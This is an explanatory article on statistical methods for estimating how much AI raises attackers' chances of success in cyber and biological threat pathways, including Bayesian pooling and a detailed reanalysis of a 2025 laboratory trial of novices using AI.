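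AI could have a similar effect without removing any steps. If it multiplied the weak actors' success rate at each of the five steps by 1.2 and did not help the strong actors, the weak actors' expected successes would rise from 2.4 to 6.0, about the same as the strong group's. An evaluation that tests only experts could miss this shift, because people who already pass 90% of the time have little room to improve.

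SaferAI's models don't show this pattern. Murray and colleagues found no strong relationship between the attacker's skill and the size of the uplift. But their scenarios also differ in target and method, so they don't cleanly test whether AI helps weaker attackers more.

### Costs add up instead of multiplying

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* also follows the attack chain, but focuses on the resources an attacker needs for each phase. Ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. The researchers call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total resources.

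Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. The researchers then selected 50 hacking challenges to test the skills that these bottlenecks require. They also proposed a "cost differential score" for each AI system, but the published results include only success rates on the challenges and a heat map of possible savings.

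If AI makes every phase of an attack 20% cheaper, the whole attack is 20% cheaper, whether it has five phases or fifty, so small savings don't compound as small gains in the chance of success do. But an attacker with a fixed budget could then make 25% more attempts, which would raise one of the other factors that SaferAI multiplies. An evaluator who uses only one of the two approaches may therefore miss part of the effect.

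The 10% threshold has a similar weakness to SaferAI's cutoff. Five phases that each take 9% of the resources for an attack together take 45%, but none of them would count as a bottleneck.

### Asking for the total directly

Some researchers skip the steps and ask experts about the final harm. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small sample of experts considered what would happen if a particular AI capability related to worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) became widely available. Their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses a similar approach for human-caused epidemics.

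A direct estimate of the total has no cutoff for small gains, and experts can allow for interactions that a simple product leaves out. In the comments on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic of the step-by-step approach suggested two such interactions. Attacks might surge if they became very profitable, and victims might improve their defences as losses grew. One of the modellers agreed, but doubted that asking for the total would work better. Experts already interpret narrow questions differently, and their answers to a broad question depend even more on their own picture of the world.

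Evaluators could ask both ways and investigate any large difference. This would also help detect the downward bias that critics of multiple-stage estimates worry about. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a survey in which forecasters were also asked about this worry.

### Measured uplift and newer AI systems

Ideally, a model's success rates with and without AI would come from controlled trials. Murray and colleagues agree but point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading state's espionage unit, and that trials can't measure systems that don't exist yet. No model from 2026 seems to multiply measured uplift along a whole threat pathway.

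The closest published example of multiplying the steps is probably *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which includes uplift estimation as one step of its method. It describes measured uplift for the full biological chain as low and not rising steadily from one model to the next. Yet leading models score around 52% on a virology test where experts average about 22%. If benchmark scores and measured uplift also diverge in cybersecurity, a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. The evidence is thin, however, because only Anthropic runs the relevant expert uplift trials, and outsiders can't replicate them.

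Demand for such models is growing faster than the methods for building them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also lists gaps that researchers need to close before they can develop robust methods.

SaferAI does not appear to have updated its estimates for newer AI systems, and its "current" level dates from October 2025. Another of its companion papers, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), warns that risk models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers constantly adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months.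 Two later AI models substantially exceeded that trend.

Even if the doubling time stayed at 4.7 months, the tasks would be about eight times as long in December 2026 as in October 2025. The "saturated" estimates are therefore probably a better guide to today's systems than the "current" ones. SaferAI's models have no level above solving the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, so progress beyond that point would not change the estimated risk until somebody chose harder benchmarks and asked the experts again.

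## How does Bayesian pooling estimate a gain from many sparse steps?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the size of the effect before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. In a pooled analysis, the results at each step also inform the estimates for the others. In the five-step example, pooling gives a typical gain of a factor of 1.15 to 1.2 per step and a 91% to 94% probability that AI helps, depending on the prior. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate the average gain, but it is much worse at showing which step AI helps with, and its estimate for the whole pathway depends heavily on the prior.

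### Three ways to treat the steps

No pooling estimates each step's effect from that step's data alone. Complete pooling assumes that AI multiplies the success rate by the same factor at every step, and estimates that factor from all the data. Partial pooling is a compromise which assumes that the effects may differ but come from a common distribution, so the data from each step helps estimate the effects at the others. If four steps showed ratios near 1.2 and a fifth showed a very noisy 0.7, most people would suspect bad luck at the fifth. Partial pooling quantifies that suspicion by pulling the fifth estimate toward the other four.

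The usual model works with logarithms of the risk ratios and has two levels:

yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". At step i, yᵢ is the observed log ratio, sᵢ is its standard error, and θᵢ (theta) is the true log ratio. Across steps of this kind, the true log ratios have an average of μ (mu) and a standard deviation, or spread, of τ (tau). The first line describes chance error from having few participants, and the second describes real differences between steps in how much AI helps.

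If μ and τ are known, the best estimate for step i is

wᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × μ, where wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + sᵢ²).

The weight wᵢ is the share of a step's estimate that comes from its own data. The rest comes from the average across steps, which pulls the estimate towards that average. This is called shrinkage. A τ of zero gives complete pooling, and a very large τ gives separate estimates. Estimates for noisy steps shrink more than those for well-measured ones. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) show this in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, using a trial of services for premature infants at eight sites. When they cut one site's sample from 138 children to 30, shrinkage at that site changed drastically.

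In the five-step example, each yᵢ is ln(1.2), or about 0.18, and each sᵢ is about 0.26. The table uses a flat prior for μ, which treats every value as equally plausible. For partial pooling, it sets τ at 0.2, which means about two thirds of steps have a true ratio within a factor of 1.22 of the typical one. Each step's own data then get a weight of 37.5%.

| Method | Ratio at one step | 95% credible interval | Probability of a gain at that step |
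| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate estimates | 1.20 | 0.72 to 1.99 | 76% |
| Partial pooling | 1.20 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 84% |
| One common effect | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.50 | 94% |

The estimate stays at 1.20 only because all five observed ratios are equal, so there are no differences between them to shrink. The intervals narrow because each step's interval also uses data from the other steps.

The 94% in the last row is one minus 0.057, the p-value from Stouffer's method. With a flat prior, complete pooling therefore provides no more evidence of a gain than the combined test, but it also estimates the gain's size and gives a range for it.

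If the steps are independent, all three methods estimate a gain of 2.49 (0.80 to 7.7) for the whole pathway, the same as multiplying the separate ratios. This agreement holds whenever the prior for μ is flat and the standard errors are equal, because pooling then changes only how the total gain is divided among the steps.

### How much does the prior matter?

A flat prior treats a hundredfold gain as just as plausible as a small one, which few people believe. A sceptical evaluator might assume one common effect across the steps and give its logarithm a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under this prior, the ratio at each step has a 95% probability of being between 0.68 and 1.48.

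To combine the prior with the data, the evaluator weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.2², or 25, and the data have a precision of 5/0.067, or 75. The updated log ratio has

mean = (75 × 0.182 + 25 × 0)/100 ≈ 0.137

standard deviation = 1/√100 = 0.1.

The pooled ratio is then 1.15, with a credible interval from 0.94 to 1.40 and a 91% probability of a gain. Over five independent steps, the ratio compounds to 2.0, with an interval from 0.74 to 5.3.

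This prior is much less sceptical about the pathway than about a single step. Because the model assumes the same effect at every step, a standard deviation of 0.2 at one step becomes 1.0 over five. Before seeing any data, the evaluator would already consider overall ratios from 0.14 to 7.1 plausible. Somebody equally sceptical about AI's effect in general could apply the same standard deviation of 0.2 in a different place and get a very different answer:

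| Prior | Overall ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that AI helps | Probability that AI at least doubles success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 2.49 | 0.80 to 7.7 | 94% | 65% |
| Sceptical about one common effect | 1.98 | 0.74 to 5.3 | 91% | 49% |
| Sceptical about each step separately | 1.41 | 0.70 to 2.8 | 83% | 16% |
| Sceptical about the whole pathway | 1.10 | 0.76 to 1.6 | 70% | under 1% |

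All four rows use the same data. An evaluator whose policy depends on whether AI doubles the chance of success could get almost any answer by choosing the prior, so the evaluator has to fix the prior before seeing the results. It also seems best to choose the prior for the whole pathway first and derive the priors for the steps from it, because otherwise dividing the work into more steps makes a large overall effect look more plausible in advance.

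In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) respond to the complaint that priors are subjective by arguing that a prior makes the researcher's assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. They recommend choosing mildly informative priors and checking, before the analysis, what results those priors would predict. They also suggest drawing on experience with earlier AI systems. Using that experience is sensible for many purposes, but when systems improve quickly, a prior based on last year's models will probably be too sceptical about this year's.

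### When the same people attempt several steps

The calculations above treat the results at different steps as independent. If the results have a correlation of 0.3 because the same people attempt every step, the interval for the common effect widens from 0.96–1.50 to 0.86–1.68, and with a flat prior the probability of a gain falls from 94% to 86%. *LearnLM* (2024), a Google report on AI for education, had a similar problem because its participants used and rated each system several times, and it uses hierarchical models to avoid "artificially inflating" the certainty of its estimates.

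For pass-or-fail data, the evaluator can model each attempt directly:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + bᵢ × Aⱼ + uⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that person j passes step i, and the logit is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The term aᵢ describes how easy the step is without AI, Aⱼ is 1 if the person has AI and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is the effect of AI at that step, and uⱼ is the person's general skill, which follows a normal distribution centred on zero. For partial pooling, the effects bᵢ follow their own normal distribution with mean μ and spread τ. Because the model uses the counts directly, it can include a step that nobody in the control arm passes, where the observed risk ratio would be infinite.

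Hong and colleagues fitted four versions of this model after their laboratory trial, with or without participant effects and with or without pooling across the five tasks. They scored each version on how well it predicted results left out of the fitting, with higher scores being better. Adding participant effects to the pooled version raised the score from about −363 to −309, while adding pooling to the version with participant effects raised it only from about −311 to −309. The data therefore strongly supported accounting for participants' skill but hardly distinguished pooled from separate task effects. They chose the version with both, which estimated a modest and very uncertain average gain.

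The coefficients in such a model describe a change in one person's odds, which can differ from the change in the group's odds. In the group in which half the people are strong and half are weak, AI multiplies a strong person's odds of passing a step by 2.25 (from 80% to 90%) and a weak person's by 1.71 (from 20% to 30%). The group's success rate rises from 50% to 60%, which multiplies its odds by only 1.5. Hong and colleagues avoided confusing the two by using the model to predict success for every participant and then calculating risk ratios from the predictions. An evaluator can similarly estimate the chance of finishing a pathway by multiplying each simulated person's chances across the steps and then averaging over people.

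The choice of scale also affects which measure of the gain the model treats as similar across steps. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% success rate to 60% (a risk ratio of 1.2) but raises a 10% rate to about 14% (a risk ratio of 1.43). A model that pools odds ratios therefore implies larger risk ratios at hard steps, whether or not the data from those steps show them.

### Counting how far people got

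To give credit for partial progress, an ordinal model uses the furthest stage that each person reached. In the proportional-odds version,

logit(chance of reaching stage k or beyond) = c_k + β × A,

where c_k describes how many people get that far without AI, A is again 1 for people with AI, and β (beta) is the effect of AI. Suppose 80%, 50%, 20% and 4% of people without AI reach four successive stages, and AI multiplies the odds by 1.5:

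| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 86% |
| Second | 50% | 60% |
| Third | 20% | 27% |
| Last | 4% | 6% |

A small study could not detect the gain at the last stage, but the first three stages also carry information about β. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into stages and fitted a separate model of this kind to each task.

The model uses one β for all the stages of a task, so it pools them completely. If AI helps people start but not finish, the model can still estimate a positive β and imply a gain at the last stage that does not exist. This is a realistic possibility, since in one of the four tasks the AI arm was ahead at every stage except the last. An ordinal result is good evidence that AI helps people make progress, but to estimate the chance of completion, an evaluator should check the last stage separately or let β vary from stage to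 stage.

### Does pooling make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling usually removes the need for a multiple-comparisons correction. Such corrections guard against false positives, but they think an effect is hardly ever exactly zero, so they worry instead about claiming an effect in the wrong direction or badly misjudging its size. The Bonferroni correction leaves every estimate unchanged and widens its interval. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, which reduces the number of extreme results and also makes the estimates more accurate.

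They tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US university admission test, at eight schools. In the simulations, the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, while the standard errors at the schools ranged from 9 to 18. The researchers compared every pair of schools without any correction:

| Result over 1,000 simulations | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
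| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

These simulations test whether one school's effect differs from another's. A capability evaluator mostly wants to know whether AI helps at all, and pooling towards a common average gives less protection against false positives on that question. Suppose AI has no effect at any of five independent steps, and the evaluator reports a gain at each step where the probability of one is at least 95%. With separate estimates and 25 people per arm, about 23% of studies would report at least one false gain. With partial pooling, the figure is about 7% if τ is 0.2 and 16% if τ is 0.5. When the model assumes that the steps are similar, pooling achieves much of the reduction in false gains that a correction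 for multiple comparisons would, but it does not guarantee any particular error rate.

Some researchers want that guarantee. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes a hierarchical model for several outcomes in which the researchers still calculate the familywise error rate and keep it below a set limit. Gelman and colleagues concede that their approach relies more heavily on the model, and that a classical correction may be reasonable when the true effects are known to be tiny. Their example is a claim that beautiful parents have more daughters, which came from one of about 20 possible comparisons.

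The argument also applies only to the quantities that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites it as a reason for making no correction, and points to its random effects for participants and for the scientific conclusions they judged. Random effects for participants would not be enough in a capability evaluation, because a model could pool people's skill and still estimate a separate effect of AI at each of the five steps. Those five estimates would be about as prone to false alarms as they would be without pooling.

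### The precedent in drug safety

Drug trials record many kinds of side effect, most of them too rare for a separate test to detect an increase. In 2004 Scott Berry and Donald Berry proposed a hierarchical model for this problem with three levels: individual side effects, the body systems they belong to, and all body systems together. Data on one side effect most strongly influence the estimates for others in the same body system. The model also allows a drug to have exactly zero effect on some side effects, which Gelman and colleagues would consider implausible.

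Berry (2012), in *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression"*, explains that if a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, the evidence for each effect is stronger than it would be alone. If only nausea increases, the evidence for that effect is weaker. Berry also calls Bonferroni and similar corrections inappropriate for safety data, because the more comparisons researchers make, the harder it becomes to show that a drug is unsafe.

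*Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials* (Xia, Ma and Carlin) extended the method to account for how long each patient was in the study. A review, *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024), found 11 Bayesian methods that use groupings of side effects, including one for ordinal data. All 11 use summary counts instead of individual patients' records, so they can't account for the same patient having several side effects. A capability study in which the same people attempt every step would need to add participant effects to these methods. The review also cites an earlier finding of no evidence that trials use the specialised methods in practice, so the methods are well developed in theory but have little track record in drug safety.

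The comparison with drug safety is also limited because a single side effect can make a drug dangerous, while an attacker has to complete every necessary step. A drug regulator can use estimates for individual side effects fairly directly, but an evaluator still has to combine the step estimates into an estimate for the whole pathway.

### What five steps can't tell the model

The spread τ determines how much to pool, but five steps provide very little information about it. If the observed ratios varied exactly as much as chance alone would produce, the standard errors in the five-step example would give a 95% confidence interval for τ from zero to about 0.7. A τ of zero means AI helps equally at every step, while a τ of 0.7 means the true ratio at a typical step differs from the average by a factor of about two. Even if the true τ were 0.26, as large as the standard errors, the usual estimate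 would be exactly zero about a quarter of the time.

A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. In the original data on the eight schools, the most likely value of τ was zero, which would give every school the same effect. Averaging kept some differences between the schools, shrinking the raw estimates from a range of −3 to 28 points to a range of 5 to 11. But with so few steps, the averaged estimates depend on the prior for τ, so evaluators should report how the results change under other reasonable priors.

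Partial pooling also assumes that the steps are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger effect at one step than at another. On a threat pathway there often is such a reason. For example, a chatbot may well help more with finding information than with work that needs manual skill. Gelman and colleagues note that a model can include such differences and pull each estimate towards the value expected for its type. This works well with 50 steps, but with five it leaves only two or three steps of each type from which to estimate that value.

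The assumption does most harm when AI helps at one decisive step. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of drug trial methods, notes that a large difference surrounded by much smaller ones shrinks towards zero. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 90% at one of five steps and changes nothing at the others, and the results match these rates. With a flat prior for μ, the estimated ratios are:

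| Spread τ | Decisive step | Each other step | All five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (common effect) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 2.36 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| No pooling | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The common-effect model gives the same answer here as in the five-step example, although AI now helps at only one step. Pooling hides the decisive step and also overstates the overall gain. (The overall figure rises because the decisive step has the smallest standard error and so gets more than a fifth of the weight in the average.)

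The estimate for a bottleneck that few people pass shrinks even more toward the average. If one person in 25 passes it without AI and four in 25 pass with AI, the observed ratio is 4, but the standard error of its logarithm is about 1.1. With τ at 0.2, the step's own data get a weight of only 3%. If the other steps average 1.2, the model estimates a ratio of about 1.25 at the bottleneck. This is a reasonable guess given so little data, but it comes almost entirely from the other steps. Evaluators should publish the separate estimates next to the pooled ones, and could use a distribution with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional large effect.

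### Tools for AI evaluations

HiBayES applies these methods to tests of AI systems on their own, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Luettgau and colleagues built it partly because running a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. They say their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates all the effects together.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues combine a model's scores on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions mostly reflects the reasoning score, whereas their hierarchical model places overall performance midway between the two scores. Another example uses GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed, so ten attempts at one task provided much less information than one attempt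 at each of ten different tasks. The researchers therefore gave each task its own success rate, much as a participant effect accounts for each person's skill.

Their default choices may not suit uplift studies. The first example has only two domains, and its prior puts 95% of the probability on a spread between them below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. That example has thousands of questions, so the data overwhelm the prior and the estimates stay far apart, at 47% and 84%. But in the five-step example, a spread of 0.1 on the same scale would give each step's own data a weight of only 3%.

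Luettgau and colleagues also say that two systems perform equivalently if the narrower of their credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule can wrongly declare equivalence in small studies. If the same number of people, about half, passed a step in each arm of 25, the two intervals would coincide, but the data would be compatible with a gain of up to 28 percentage points. An equivalence test against a gain chosen in advance avoids this mistake.

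A newer package, evalstats, takes the more cautious approach of reporting no statistics for fewer than 15 data points (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026). A hierarchical model will give an estimate for a step with five participants, but most of it will come from the other steps and the prior.

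## What did the 2025 laboratory trial with novices find?

The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many beginners completed a laboratory workflow with and without mid-2025 AI systems. Four of 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. But the group with AI got further on most of the tasks. With only nine finishers in total, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

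### How the trial worked

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to produce but not how, and gave no training apart from a safety course and a four-hour introduction to using AI, which both arms took.

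The internet arm could search, watch videos and read forums, but a firewall blocked AI tools. The AI arm had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available only for about the last quarter of the sessions, so most of the evidence concerns earlier models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

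The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, but participants didn't need their own assembled DNA to attempt virus production.

Participants knew which arm they were in. To keep this from the assessors, two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled the samples from the different arms together. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and a detailed analysis plan after it had started but before they learned who had used AI. They also made two late changes before learning this, so neither could have been an attempt to favour one arm. They replaced the planned statistical test with an exact one because so few people had succeeded, and lowered the standard for virus production fivefold because limits on the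 supplied materials had made the original one too hard.

### Nine finishers

The table gives the planned tests. The p-values are one-sided, so a value well above 0.5 means that the AI arm did worse.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Liquid handling | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
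| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The main result, in the first row, contains very little information because so few people finished. If two more people with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been almost 2 instead of 0.79. With five finishers in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13, a ratio of roughly 2.6, for the difference to be statistically significant.

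Far fewer participants finished than the planners had assumed. Using the completion rate observed in the internet arm, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and roughly two out of three such trials would miss an effect of that size.

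The trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not make untrained people five times as likely to finish these tasks in eight weeks. The interval ends at 2.62, well below the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that matters for safety. The trial provides little evidence about whether the models had a much smaller effect.

### The decision not to correct

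Hong and colleagues did not correct the tests of individual tasks for multiple comparisons. They reasoned that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill, so a correction would be "overly conservative". This is close to Rubin's position that separate claims about separate tasks need no correction. No task reached significance in the analysis of all 153 participants, so a correction would not have changed which results were significant in that analysis.

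In cell culture, the AI arm's lead became significant in a second analysis, which covered only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Among all participants, the AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). The paper's discussion states that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance".

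Under the rule proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues, that sentence needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because it singles out one task for its small p-value. The plan had four secondary outcomes, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125, and neither 0.025 nor 0.02 would pass. The attendance criterion is another weakness. Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but using AI could influence who keeps attending. Similar numbers left each arm (12 without AI and 13 with it), but the people who left could still have differed between the arms.

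Cell culture is still the task where AI most likely had a real effect. Both analyses estimate a gain, and participants with AI needed fewer attempts. But the evidence is roughly what one would expect from the best of several noisy results. The paper's abstract reports a p-value of 0.059 and no significant difference in any task, which describes the evidence better than the discussion does.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

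To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided each task except liquid handling into five to seven steps, from starting the task to meeting the full standard. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps and a lower one only at the last step of DNA assembly.

The steps are nested, since each one mostly counts people who passed the one before. The odds for 22 independent coin flips, which would give a result this lopsided about once in 180,000 tries, therefore don't apply. Suppose 60 people with AI and 50 without it start a task, and AI has no effect after that, so four in five people in each arm pass each later step. The AI arm will lead at all five steps, by 60 to 50, 48 to 40, 38 to 32, 31 to 26 and 25 to 20, because of the single difference at the start.

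The tally is therefore closer to four results than to 22. If AI had no effect and the four tasks were independent, the AI arm would lead in all four about 6% of the time. That chance is higher when the same people attempt all four tasks.

Active Site reports a different tally in its newsletter, with the AI arm ahead at 16 of 17 steps. Neither document explains the difference. Active Site most likely counted only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in total, including the one exception.

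The tally also depends on which thresholds the researchers chose. For virus production, they had registered an intermediate milestone in advance. Ten people in each arm reached it, so the AI arm, which was slightly larger, had a marginally lower success rate. The tally of 22 steps uses a looser threshold for virus production, and the AI arm is ahead on that measure. With the registered milestone, the tally would have been 20 of 22. That milestone was a poor marker of progress anyway, because 14 people in the AI arm met the full standard for virus production while only ten reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier.

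The ordinal models account for the nesting by counting a single early lead once instead of five times. They give a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. The four estimates come from overlapping groups of people, and the paper doesn't combine them. They concern progress rather than completion, and for DNA assembly the estimated effects on the two had opposite signs.

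### A gain that appears when the tasks are pooled

Because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five in a hierarchical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but the two intervals come from different calculations about different quantities.)

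The researchers say they decided on this analysis after seeing the results. An unplanned analysis gives researchers many chances to find a method that produces an interesting answer. They limited this by using cross-validation to choose among their four models, comparing how well each one predicted left-out results. That is better than choosing by the size of the estimated effect, although a model can predict individual results well and still be wrong about the effect of AI. They report that all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates and differed mainly on individual tasks, so the choice of model probably didn't matter much for the headline figure. Cross-validation can't correct for the decision to pool the results, which was also made after seeing them.

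Like the pooled model, a much simpler calculation suggests that AI probably helped somewhat on average. Based on the published success rates, people with AI passed an average of 1.95 of the five tasks, compared with 1.70 for people without it. Testing the difference in total score gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04 if success at one task is unrelated to success at another, or about 0.09 if the average correlation between tasks is 0.2, which seems more realistic. This analysis was also unplanned, and over half of the gain comes from cell culture.

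The "typical task" is a hypothetical task from the same family as the five that participants attempted. With data from only five tasks, the interval for a new one depends partly on the prior, which Hong and colleagues describe only as weakly informative. They say that the upper limit of 2.62 likely rules out larger effects, but this limit applies to a single task rather than a whole pathway.

The trial's results differ partly because the analyses measure different things and use different amounts of data. The test of the main outcome depends on nine people who finished. The pooled model uses 279 successes across five tasks, and the ordinal models also use the partial progress of people who never succeeded at a task. The analyses with more data favour AI more clearly, but they measure less directly whether AI helps people finish.

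### Why isn't the overall ratio 2.9?

If AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, it should multiply the chance of completing three such tasks by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The same statistical model's estimate for the three-task core sequence is only 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the published counts account for much of it.

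The observed ratios for the three core tasks were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, so 1.42 is not their average. Multiplied together, they give about 1.6. DNA assembly lowers this product because the AI arm did slightly worse on it, and cell culture has limited room for improvement because more than half of the internet arm already succeeded.

Success was also concentrated in the same people:

| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
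| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the three success rates | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.62 |
| People who passed all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

If success on the tasks had been independent, about one person in each arm would have finished, but four did in one arm and five in the other. The trial's design caused part of this overlap in who succeeded, because nobody could attempt virus production without first growing cells successfully. Differences in skill, effort and attendance presumably caused part of it too. As in the earlier half-strong, half-weak example, the overlap lowers the overall ratio.

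The AI arm did better on two of the three core tasks, but fewer of its participants passed all three. Without AI, nine people succeeded at virus production, and five of them also passed the other two core tasks. With AI, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four of them passed the other two. Most of the extra successes came from people who failed at DNA assembly. A difference of this size between such small groups would arise by chance fairly often, so it needs no deeper explanation.

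The two model estimates probably also describe different people. The figure of 1.42 is a prediction for hypothetical new participants. The core sequence figure appears to be for the trial's own participants and to use an estimate of each person's skill. Those skill estimates reflect who finished, and slightly more people finished without AI, so they would lower the ratio.

It isn't clear how much each of these reasons contributes. The paper describes the calculation of its risk ratios in a single sentence, which leaves some doubt about how the researchers turned the model's predictions for separate tasks into a ratio for the whole sequence. They have published their analysis code, so someone could find out by recalculating the ratio with and without each feature.

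Cubing the pooled estimate would be a mistake for now, because it would suggest an almost threefold gain from AI in a trial where fewer people finished with AI than without it. Cubing the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.4 to 18, which includes nearly every answer an evaluator might have believed before the trial.

### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI gave a modest benefit and that benchmarks may overestimate how much it helps in a physical laboratory. The contrast with tests on a computer is large. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 commentary, compares the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That study describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.4.

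*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones, but says the physical barriers might matter much less if a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The commentary also describes the trial's 1.4-fold gain as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the figure refers to success at a whole task.

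Several of the trial's observations fit the idea that hands-on skill was the barrier. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants in the AI arm came to see AI as less useful, while those in the internet arm increasingly believed it would have helped them. Heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. However, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model, so the trial may also have measured how well beginners use AI.

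In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at how participants chose materials and a method for the DNA assembly task, a step that requires no manual skill.

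Many people in the AI arm requested several alternative materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. In their last attempt, however, only 33 of the 60 used the correct materials, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method.

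The success rate for the hands-on part is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the task, compared with 14 in the internet arm. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose incorrectly might have failed anyway for practical reasons.

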